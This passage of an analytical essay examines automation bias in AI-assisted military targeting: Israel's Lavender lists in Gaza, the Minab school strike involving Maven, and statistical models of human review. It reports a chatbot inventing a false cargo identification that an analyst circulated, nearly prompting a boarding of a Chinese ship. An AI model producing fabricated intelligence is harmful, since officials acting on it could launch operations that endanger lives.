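A larger problem is that the threshold changed, and an error rate measured at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate among people added at a lower one. B. said 37,000 was the peak, and that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose 20,000 people scored above the original threshold and 10 per cent of them were wrongly marked. If lowering the threshold added 17,000 people, 30 per cent of them wrongly marked, the list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent.

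It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. +972 says they tested for "affiliation with Hamas", which could include police officers and civil defence workers. Sources said that Lavender sometimes marked such people, and that its training data included civil defence workers. If the staff counted these people as correct, the share of civilians on the list was higher than 10 per cent.

None of these figures is a count of deaths. The accounts conflict on dates. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Others said the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said everyone marked went into the tracking software a few weeks later. How many people died because Lavender misidentified them depends heavily on which account is right. Two sources said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths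 for each junior militant. When the man targeted was not a militant, those deaths brought no military gain.

### Checking only that the target was a man

Sources told +972 that the only identity check required for junior targets was whether the person was male. The reasoning was that Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said it did not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's.

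Checking the target's sex makes sense as a first filter, because finding a woman is good evidence that the software is wrong. It might catch a militant's phone that his wife was now using. But finding a man is hardly any evidence that the software is right, so a reviewer who checks nothing else is using a stereotype as verification.

Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, of whom 90 are militants, all men, and ten are mistakes. If nine of the ten mistakes are also men, checking that each target is male removes one person and raises the share of militants among those left from 90 per cent to 90.9. If five of the mistakes are men and five are women, the share rises to 94.7 per cent. The known mistakes suggest that the first case is closer to reality. According to B., most of them occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", all of whom would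 pass the check.

The filter was even cruder than the label "military-age male", because it apparently ignored age. One source said that Lavender marked some minors and that being over 17 "was not a condition".

### The military's reply and the Washington Post's account

In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied having an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It also said that analysts must independently verify every target, and that appearing in the database is not enough to make someone a target.

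The Israeli military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture, which +972 obtained on video, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a machine that rated people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He was describing a 2021 operation and also stressed that people made the decisions. Three people familiar with the systems separately told the Post that Lavender scores people. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said it was using AI to select many targets in real time.

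The officers describe how people reviewed targets in practice, while the IDF's statements describe what its rules require. A rule requiring an independent examination does not show that the examinations were thorough. The officers may be wrong, some units may have ignored the rule, or commanders may have waived it. The two IDF statements give no review times or error rate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

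The Post's investigation found more variation than +972 did. Vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two people said that confirming a Lavender prediction had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence, but that the requirement dropped to one at the start of the war. "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work," another said. An intelligence officer described poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division who attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

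| Claim | Who supports it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts used the Gospel and Lavender | The IDF and unnamed sources | Confirmed, as aids to analysts |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four unnamed sources in +972 Magazine | Denies that a kill list exists |
| About 10 per cent were errors | Unnamed sources in +972 | No figure given |
| Reviews took 20 seconds | One unnamed officer in +972 | No time given; says analysts must verify independently |
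| Reviewers checked only sex | Unnamed sources in +972, as the standard procedure; one in the Post, "at certain times" | Says identification must meet legal definitions |

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, but many were anonymous because describing military technology without approval is a crime in Israel. Some may also have spoken to +972, so the two investigations may not be fully independent. Both support the claims that the army relaxed its checks early in the war and that at times it checked only the target's sex, and I would give these claims the most weight. The evidence that checking only sex was the rule for all junior targets is weaker.

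### What has emerged since

The main new testimony comes from 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice in September 2026. According to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*, the film builds on reporting that +972, its sister outlet Local Call and the Guardian published between 2023 and 2025, so it does not independently confirm that work.

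One participant says Lavender flagged up to 70,000 phone numbers and made mistakes, according to UA.News' *NAZA Premieres in Venice Featuring Testimony From Israeli Military Personnel*, a second-hand summary of Australian coverage. Since one person may use several phones, that count neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 37,000 people. Abraham says that he drew on more than 100 confidential sources and that several people corroborated each key claim.

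The IDF replied that "human personnel only" select and approve strikes, and that nobody can verify who the documentary's witnesses are, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. The newspaper's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* adds that the filmmakers did not ask the military to respond before release, and that the 24 witnesses do not all corroborate one another because they discuss different subjects.

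Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, attributes the haste to political pressure. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The army did not have 5,000 approved targets at the time, but by day 35 it said it had attacked 15,000.

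The claim that reviews were hasty rests on the testimony. That pace, about 430 targets a day, does not prove it by itself, because if 300 people had shared the work, each would have had one or two targets a day to review.

### Trusting the machine and being told to trust it

An analyst who has been ordered to accept the software's answer may do so without trusting it, so his agreement is not evidence of automation bias. Much of the reliance that +972 reports was ordered in this way. Several of its sources had doubts about Lavender. One was bothered that the training data included civil defence workers, and another called each of the characteristics it looked for inaccurate. The procedure they described did not require anyone to act on such doubts.

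B. seems to have trusted Lavender. He said it had "proven itself", and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He also said that officers had checked more at first, until they found Lavender was usually right. Complacency normally develops this way, but here the reduced checking became the protocol. A new officer would have followed it whatever he thought of Lavender, so training him to be more sceptical would have changed little.

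To find out how much individual bias contributed, researchers would need to study officers who had both the time and permission to reject a name. The hours-long reviews are the closest example in the Post's account, but no one has published how many names those reviewers rejected.

Whoever approved wholesale use of Lavender did not necessarily overrate it either, since they knew its estimated error rate and accepted it. Suppose a careful check takes an hour and catches half of the errors. At a 10 per cent error rate, 20 hours of checking would take one wrongly marked person off the list. Declining to do that work means putting a low value on that person's life and his family's lives, or a very high value on speed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the military's use of these tools was more about speed than accuracy.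 Automation bias could still have affected the decision if commanders assumed that Lavender would remain 90 per cent accurate after they lowered the threshold.

Senior commanders may not have known when they were relying on software rather than an analyst. According to the Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to commanders did not distinguish algorithms' findings from those of human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said.

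## What part did reliance on AI play in the Minab school strike and other recent US cases?

Reliance on AI probably helped an old error remain in place until American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, but AI did not introduce the error. US intelligence had classed the building as part of a naval base years before planners entered it in the Maven Smart System, and nobody had corrected the entry. Another case that spring, in which nobody died, provides clearer evidence of a person accepting a machine's wrong answer. An analyst passed on a chatbot's false identification of a Chinese ship's cargo, and American forces were preparing to board the ship when officials discovered the mistake.

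### A school on file as a naval base

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) puts them at more than 170. The newspaper's account of what went wrong comes from anonymous officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation. Other outlets credit the same findings to Bloomberg, so the many articles that repeat them do not independently confirm them.

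The school building was once inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, whose naval installation is less than 100 yards away. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall went up between the two sites between 2013 and 2016, and that Reuters found the school had its own website. The Los Angeles Times dates the last of the new walls and entrances to 2017. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

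Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't linked to the main database planners use to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without changing its entry.

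The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery, far beyond the Joint Chiefs' 2009 limit for damage estimates. But the age of the imagery may not explain the mistake, because the pitch and the painted walls were visible in a 2018 picture and should have been visible in one from 2019. Unless the picture was poor, either nobody looked at it closely or somebody looked and saw a naval facility because it was labelled as one in the file.

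### A thousand targets in a day

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this order shortened the time for finalising targets. Planners entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing the list to several minutes.

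It is unclear how much of the targeting AI did. Military Times reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model embedded in Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets. But the New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps intelligence officers find points of interest and does not directly create targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly points out that none of the reporting shows an AI system choosing the school by itself.

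Software that ranks targets by importance does not check what each target is. If the file describes a school as a naval facility, and the software ranks naval facilities highly, it will rank the school highly too. A high ranking is therefore no evidence that the file is correct, although a busy planner might assume that a recommended site had already been checked. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, which Military Times puts at roughly 60 per cent, has little bearing on Minab, because the target there seems to have come from a database rather than an algorithm's reading of an image.

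Several people could still have caught the mistake. American doctrine includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

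The civilian harm mitigation staff did not review the site either. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, as Michigan Public (2026) notes, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled it back. According to the Los Angeles Times, he cut civilian harm teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials blamed the missing review on these cuts and on a decision to leave the staff out of planning.

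If each review took an hour, ten people could have covered 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks, and one person in about six months. The officials' account does not establish whether a review would have exposed the error, but it might well have, since reviewers' work includes mapping civilian life around a target and the school had a website.

### The warning that never came

Officials involved in the inquiry said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If those personnel left the Minab file unchecked because no warning appeared, they made an omission error. Planners may also have made a commission error if they took Maven's recommendation as confirmation of what the building was, but the officials' claim is about a missing alert.

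To establish the omission error, investigators would have to show that the people who handled the Minab file expected Maven to warn them, and that they would otherwise have checked the target themselves. The public evidence shows only that a check would probably have revealed a school. The officials spoke of "some" personnel but did not say whether any of them worked on Minab. With 1,000 targets to finish, the people who handled the file might have skipped the check even if they had not expected a warning.

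It is also unclear why anyone expected a warning. In Skitka's flight experiment, the aid announced most events, so the absence of an alert usually meant that nothing was wrong. If software never checks for outdated files, the absence of a warning is no evidence that a file is current. For example, if 10 of 1,000 target files are out of date and the software flags eight of them with no false alarms, two of the 992 unflagged files are out of date, or 0.2 per cent. If the software doesn't check, all 1,000 files go unflagged and 1 per cent of them are out of date. A planner who wrongly believes that the software checks would therefore underestimate the risk that an unflagged file is out of date by a factor of five.

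Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

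This denial does more to clear the software than its users. If Maven was not meant to find stale intelligence, relying on it to do so was automation bias. Some of the fault might still lie with whoever trained the users or led them to expect more of Maven.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many outdated files they miss, and planners now have more reason to assume that a target is valid if nothing is flagged. Whether the functions would have caught the error at Minab depends on which records they search, and they could have used the analyst's 2019 note only if they had access to the system that held it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also hope for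 automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would not depend on the military's own files.

### Was it simply human error?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which they attributed to a human error common in wartime. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because they had supplied Maven with outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly just flown to its assigned coordinates.

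They are probably right about where the error began. A team with paper maps and the same database could also have bombed the school. But the inquiry officials were explaining why nobody caught the error. Automation bias is itself a human error, so blaming people does not rule it out.

Haste is a more serious rival explanation, since the staff may not have had time to open the file. But the building had been a school for years, so it could have been checked long before the strike, whereas the Patriot crew believed a missile was a minute away. Spending two hours on each of 1,000 targets would have taken 50 analysts one working week. Central Command could have done much of that work before the order came, at least for fixed sites that had been in its files for years. Commanders may have left it undone because they did not want to spare the staff, or because they thought the files were sound.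 If they thought so because the files were in Maven, automation bias affected the decision about when to check targets as well as the individual check.

The people giving these accounts also have their own interests. Blaming software or staff cuts takes some responsibility away from the officers who approved the target, and Palantir has a $1.3 billion contract to protect.

The Pentagon's report could settle some of this, but it had not appeared by late October. The Pentagon plans to withhold it until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to the Straits Times article *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, even though, according to the Associated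 Press (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. UN investigators have found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very likely right, but this does not answer the lawmakers' questions, because a person can approve a target without verifying it.

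### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September that the claim was false and that AI had helped to produce it. The misidentification came from the AI itself, not from an old database.

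An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four of CNN's sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials found the error when they examined the intelligence more closely, shortly before the operation was due to begin.

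The analyst appears to have made a commission error, but it is hard to judge how avoidable it was. CNN could not identify the cargo, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The accounts do not give the analyst's question or the wording of the manifest, or describe any checks on the answer. If the manifest plainly listed something harmless, a glance at it would have exposed the mistake, but if it listed equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, a careful analyst working without AI might have reached the same conclusion.

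The chatbot could have invented a fact, misread a technical term or drawn a bad inference from an ambiguous intercept. One of CNN's sources called the error a hallucination, the usual term for something an AI system makes up, and said it was not an isolated case in the intelligence community. Most second-hand accounts attribute the misidentification to the chatbot, but the summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* refers to nuclear arms on board, although CNN's sources spoke only of components.

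Several sources told CNN that young analysts are used to these tools and more likely to trust them without questioning them enough, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Some older officials thought AI had put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. Either could explain what happened, but no account gives this analyst's age or workload. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

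Unlike the analyst, the officers who received the report apparently did not know until the last moment that a chatbot had helped to write it. Until then they were trusting what looked like an analyst's work, so their reliance was not automation bias. Israeli commanders reportedly faced the same difficulty in Gaza.

A closer look prevented the operation, perhaps because boarding a Chinese ship is a single, politically dangerous act that attracts senior officials' attention, while one building on a list of 1,000 does not. But no public account explains what prompted the closer look, so it could have been a standard procedure or one person's hunch.

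### Somalia and other early uses of Maven

American forces were using Maven's algorithms years before the war with Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept in November, looks at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Its main finding is that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI to American targeting. It also found no evidence that AI reduced harm, which is a weaker claim and much easier to support.

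The number of American strikes that used Maven's algorithms remains classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. They can only compare the years before and after December 2017, and anything else that changed around then will distort that comparison.

The United States carried out 48 air strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president, an average of six a year, and 63 in 2019 alone, according to figures reported by Common Dreams. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. More strikes under looser rules would probably have harmed more civilians with or without AI.

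Dividing the harm by the number of strikes would adjust for the faster pace but not for the new rules. Suppose that under the old rules there were six strikes a year and 10 per cent of them harmed civilians. Under looser rules there are 60 a year, and 20 per cent would harm civilians without Maven, but Maven lowers this to 15 per cent. The number of harmful strikes still rises from 0.6 to nine a year, and the rate per strike rises by half, even though Maven prevents three of the 12 harmful strikes that would otherwise occur each year. Safer tactics introduced in the same years could also hide harm that Maven caused.

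The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces have killed between 91 and 167 civilians there since 2007. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information for the years before 2019, so part of any increase could come from the change in who was counting.

Official figures are of little help in judging Maven's effect on civilian casualties. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, but that the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. The official count rose from zero to two after Maven arrived, but both deaths came from one strike, which is no basis for blaming Maven.

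Even a perfect count of civilian deaths would be indirect evidence of automation bias, because it would include bystanders and would not show whether an operator had accepted a wrong detection.

Maven's part in a strike in Syria is better known. Shabibi, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, writes that during the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

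Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was taking the men inside for enemies, and no published evidence shows that the software suggested this. The alert may still have made an ordinary vehicle look suspicious, much as the warning about a white Corolla did in Kabul.

Less evidence is available about the American strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. If he was a bystander, his death is not evidence of automation bias.

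### How the cases compare

The table ranks the cases by the strength of the public evidence for automation bias, strongest first, and not by how much harm each case caused.

| Case | Evidence of reliance on AI | Could the user have found the mistake? | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | An analyst circulated a chatbot's wrong answer | Probably, since officials found it on closer inspection | Ambiguous intelligence that could also have misled a person |
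| Minab, 2026 | Inquiry officials say some staff expected Maven to flag stale files | Yes, from satellite images or the school's website | Haste and an uncorrected database |
| Barisha, 2019 | A commander attacked a vehicle that Maven had detected | Unknown | The commander's own misjudgment during a raid |
| Iraq, 2024 | Maven helped to identify the targets | Unknown | Harm to a bystander |
| Somalia, from December 2017 | Maven was in use, but its part in particular strikes is secret | Unknown | More strikes under looser rules |

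The ship case is the strongest example of automation bias because a specific analyst passed on a machine's wrong answer. Nobody has publicly linked the staff who trusted Maven too much to the file on the Minab school. The ship case is only slightly stronger, though, because the officials who found that the cargo had been misidentified may have had information the analyst lacked, and the whole account rests on one news organisation's anonymous sources. Minab would be the strongest example if the Pentagon's report showed that the people handling the school's file left it alone because Maven had raised no alert. If the report showed that they never had time to open it, the argument for automation bias there would be much weaker.

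## Can a human check catch the machine's errors when both share the same assumptions?

A human check works best when the reviewer and the machine make different mistakes. If both assume that anyone digging at night is a bomber, the reviewer will approve the farmers whom the software wrongly flagged as targets, however long he looks at them.

Automation bias and misidentification combine when developers build human ideas about who looks like a fighter into software, as labels on its training data, features it searches for or a threshold for flagging someone. The software turns those ideas into a score. A reviewer who holds the same ideas takes a score that matches his own impression as independent confirmation. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes experiments in which people treated agreement as a sign that advice was reliable. This helped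 them when the advice was independent of their own opinion, but misled them when the researchers made it depend on their first answer.

### How stereotypes enter the software

Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, trace bias from the training data through design and use to the review afterwards. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, covers much of the same material, drawing on five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed invented cases. Both works explain how bias could enter a targeting system, but neither measures how much bias a working system contains.

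Many systems learn from examples that people have labelled, so if analysts labelled them by a stereotype, the software learns the stereotype. Bode and Bhila imagine a system built on the assumption that any devout Muslim is an extremist. Testing may not expose the problem if the test uses the same analysts' labels. In the earlier example, 10 of the 59 men digging by the road were fighters. If analysts label all 59 as fighters, software that flags every digger will score 100 per cent against those labels, although only 17 per cent of the people it flags are fighters.

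When fighters wear no uniform, developers also rely on proxies, which are things the software can detect in place of what they want to know, such as prepaid phone cards or movement in armed groups. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, a short companion to the SIPRI report, point out that migrant workers may also use prepaid cards and men may carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. Contacts can mislead too. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that software could link someone to an enemy because they went to the same school or have an acquaintance in common. A shopkeeper in a small town will have such links to nearly everyone, including fighters.

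War can also make a proxy less accurate. SIPRI uses the term "data drift" for a mismatch that develops between conditions on the ground and the training data, for example because civilians have begun to move differently. Lavender reportedly raised a person's score if they often changed phones or addresses. Families who flee bombing change address repeatedly and may lose their phones, so this sign probably became less informative as the war in Gaza went on.

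Records of past strikes can reinforce a stereotype in the system. Suppose an armed force attacks 20 of the 59 diggers, three or four of whom are fighters, and records all 20 as fighters. If developers add those records to the training data, the next version will have 20 apparent confirmations that night-time diggers are fighters. Bode and Bhila warn of such a loop, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions unless a review catches them. They cite no case of it in targeting software, but the strike at Tokhar suggests that false records of this kind exist.

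The software may also be trained on too few examples of ordinary civilian life. Drone crews mostly film people they already suspect, so an archive could hold many hours of people digging to plant bombs and very few of farmers clearing ditches. A system trained on it would underestimate how often civilians dig, just as a crew with the same stereotype does. SIPRI's experts worried that software unfamiliar with local religious practice might classify a gathering at a building as enemy activity. They also worried that it might classify shouting or a failure to respond as hostile when the person has a disability. A human reviewer could well make the same mistake about disability, since American soldiers in Afghanistan shot mentally impaired people without any such software.

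### What a second check adds

Suppose the software flags the 59 diggers and sends them to a reviewer. Let *K*<sub>F</sub> be the share of the flagged fighters he approves for attack and *K*<sub>C</sub> the share of the flagged civilians he approves. Then

odds that an approved person is a fighter = odds before the review × *K*<sub>F</sub> / *K*<sub>C</sub>

A reviewer with good evidence of his own might approve 90 per cent of the fighters and clear 90 per cent of the civilians. *K*<sub>F</sub> / *K*<sub>C</sub> is then 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the odds rise from 10:49 to 90:49. He spares 44 civilians, but about five of the 14 people he approves as targets are civilians.

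If he accepts 70 per cent of the flags unchecked and reviews the other 30 per cent as accurately as before, *K*<sub>F</sub> rises to 0.97 and *K*<sub>C</sub> to 0.73. The review then multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

In the last case he opens every file but misreads the same cue as the software. In four of every five files, the digging is the most striking thing in the video, and he approves the person because of it. In the fifth he notices something else and judges as well as the first reviewer did. *K*<sub>F</sub> is 0.98, *K*<sub>C</sub> is 0.82, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.2.

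| Review | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Every file, on separate evidence | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| 30% of files on separate evidence, the rest unchecked | 10 | 36 | 21% |
| Every file, but four-fifths by the software's own cue | 10 | 40 | 20% |

The last two reviewers do about equally badly, but an inspector would catch only the one who skipped files, because the other opened all 59. More time would help the reviewer who skipped files but not the other, who thinks farmers never dig at night and may also be surer of his answers. If he believes his review is worth a factor of 9, he will put the chance that an approved person is a fighter at 65 per cent when it is 20. Similarly, in an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025), people who researched an AI system's answers online became more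 confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

An ordinary test of the reviewer could miss the problem as well. There were 980 civilian men near the road, and 931 of them did not dig. A reviewer who clears all 931 and none of the 49 diggers has cleared 95 per cent of the civilians, which looks excellent. But the software sends him only the diggers, and among those he clears nobody. To find out what a review adds, one has to measure it on the people the software flags. (The check in Gaza that a target was male fails this test, if most of the people wrongly marked were men.)

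### Do people filter out a machine's bias?

The most directly relevant experiments come from civilian administration. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. If people reviewing military targets behave the same way, they will be least likely to object to a mistaken identification when it fits a stereotype. But the pattern did not appear in another experiment, with civil servants. The researchers suggest that a recent benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they proposed it to explain a result they had not expected.

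A larger study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed advice from a discriminatory AI as readily as advice from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, adds that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination, though this is less certain than the finding that it failed to prevent it.

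Reviews of human oversight in general disagree about how poorly it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that the vast majority of research shows that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the results mixed and points to cases where operators caught automated errors. Both could be right, since people catch bizarre errors more easily than plausible ones.

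### Could the machine correct the human?

Software is free of the panic, fatigue and grief that can distort a soldier's judgment. It could also keep inconvenient facts on the screen. In Uruzgan, a system that displayed the analysts' original report of a child beside each later version might have stopped people from weakening it. Software could also alert a crew to civilians they had overlooked.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that doctors and language models could catch each other's errors because they tend to fail in different ways. In a survey of 6,695 physicians, those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report having made a major error. Language models don't get tired, but their accuracy can change when the same clinical facts are reordered, and they can give different answers to an identical question. The paper cites a comparison on 2,133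 written cases in which doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than models' errors differed from each other. This is good evidence, at least for diagnosis, for pairing a machine with a person rather than with a second, similar machine.

In targeting, how many of a crew's oversights the software catches depends on how developers train it. Suppose that crews overlook civilians in 20 of every 100 attacks on places where civilians are present. If the software spots the civilians in 70 per cent of those 20 cases, six cases remain in which they go unnoticed. But software trained on footage that similar crews labelled may miss the same people. If it spots them in only 10 per cent of the cases, 18 remain.

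A tool that only warns of civilians has one clear advantage over a tool that nominates targets, because its false alarms do not put civilians on a target list. They do delay or cancel attacks on real fighters, which can get soldiers killed. Crews may also treat the absence of a warning as proof that no civilians are there. Bruun and Bo note that software trained on few images of people in wheelchairs may fail to detect them, and SIPRI adds that a system that infers civilian presence from phone activity could miss people without phones.

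A correction also helps only if people use it. The Vincennes crew missed the correct altitude on their own consoles, and correct labels did not noticeably help the Australian trainee officers. The best evidence that a machine can correct human bias is the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, in which the fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. The decisions in that study were very different from choosing whom to attack.

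### What independence would require

Reviewers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a classic software experiment that Amoei and colleagues describe, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Later failures of this kind occurred because some cases are hard for everyone. Mammograms that are difficult for radiologists are often difficult for AI too. A person and a machine could likewise both misidentify a blurred figure in an infrared video, even if they share no stereotype.

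The reviewer therefore needs evidence that the software did not use. SIPRI recommends cross-checking the software's output against other sources, but two sources are not independent if both copied the same database entry, as could easily have happened with the school at Minab. Reviewers would also need to know what the training data contained. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, though some technical experts doubt that anyone can audit a machine-learning system well enough. Collecting better data on civilian life also has a drawback, because it means more surveillance of those civilians.

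The order of the two judgements matters because the first can influence the second. In a medical trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model repeated every one of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it answered second, and in 3 per cent when it answered first. The researchers analysed only 58 cases, and did so after the trial, but the gap is very large. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. An analyst reviewing targets could do the same, but if the software sends him only people it has flagged, he already knows how it classified them. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged people would hide this but double his work.

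Staff would need enough time to do this, and some would need to know how people in the area live. When the reviewer and the software disagree, somebody else has to decide without automatically siding with either, so Amoei and colleagues send such cases to a second clinician who is independent of the first. Reviewers may also become less independent after using a system for a long time. Bode and Bhila point to research suggesting that people can absorb a system's bias and keep it after they stop using the system.

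Amoei and colleagues propose directly measuring whether the person's and the model's errors are independent, by counting the cases that both get wrong. In their invented example, doctors err in 9.5 per cent of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5 per cent. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases. Both are wrong in 15, so the second check is weaker than it would be with independent errors.

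An armed force would struggle to run this audit because it would need a large sample and would need to know who in it was a fighter. Amoei and colleagues calculate that if the hospital accepts a rate of joint errors up to 1.2 times the expected rate, a pair whose errors are independent would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. A hospital can often establish the right diagnosis later, but a targeting staff that records the dead as fighters by default would be checking its reviewers against records based on its own assumptions.

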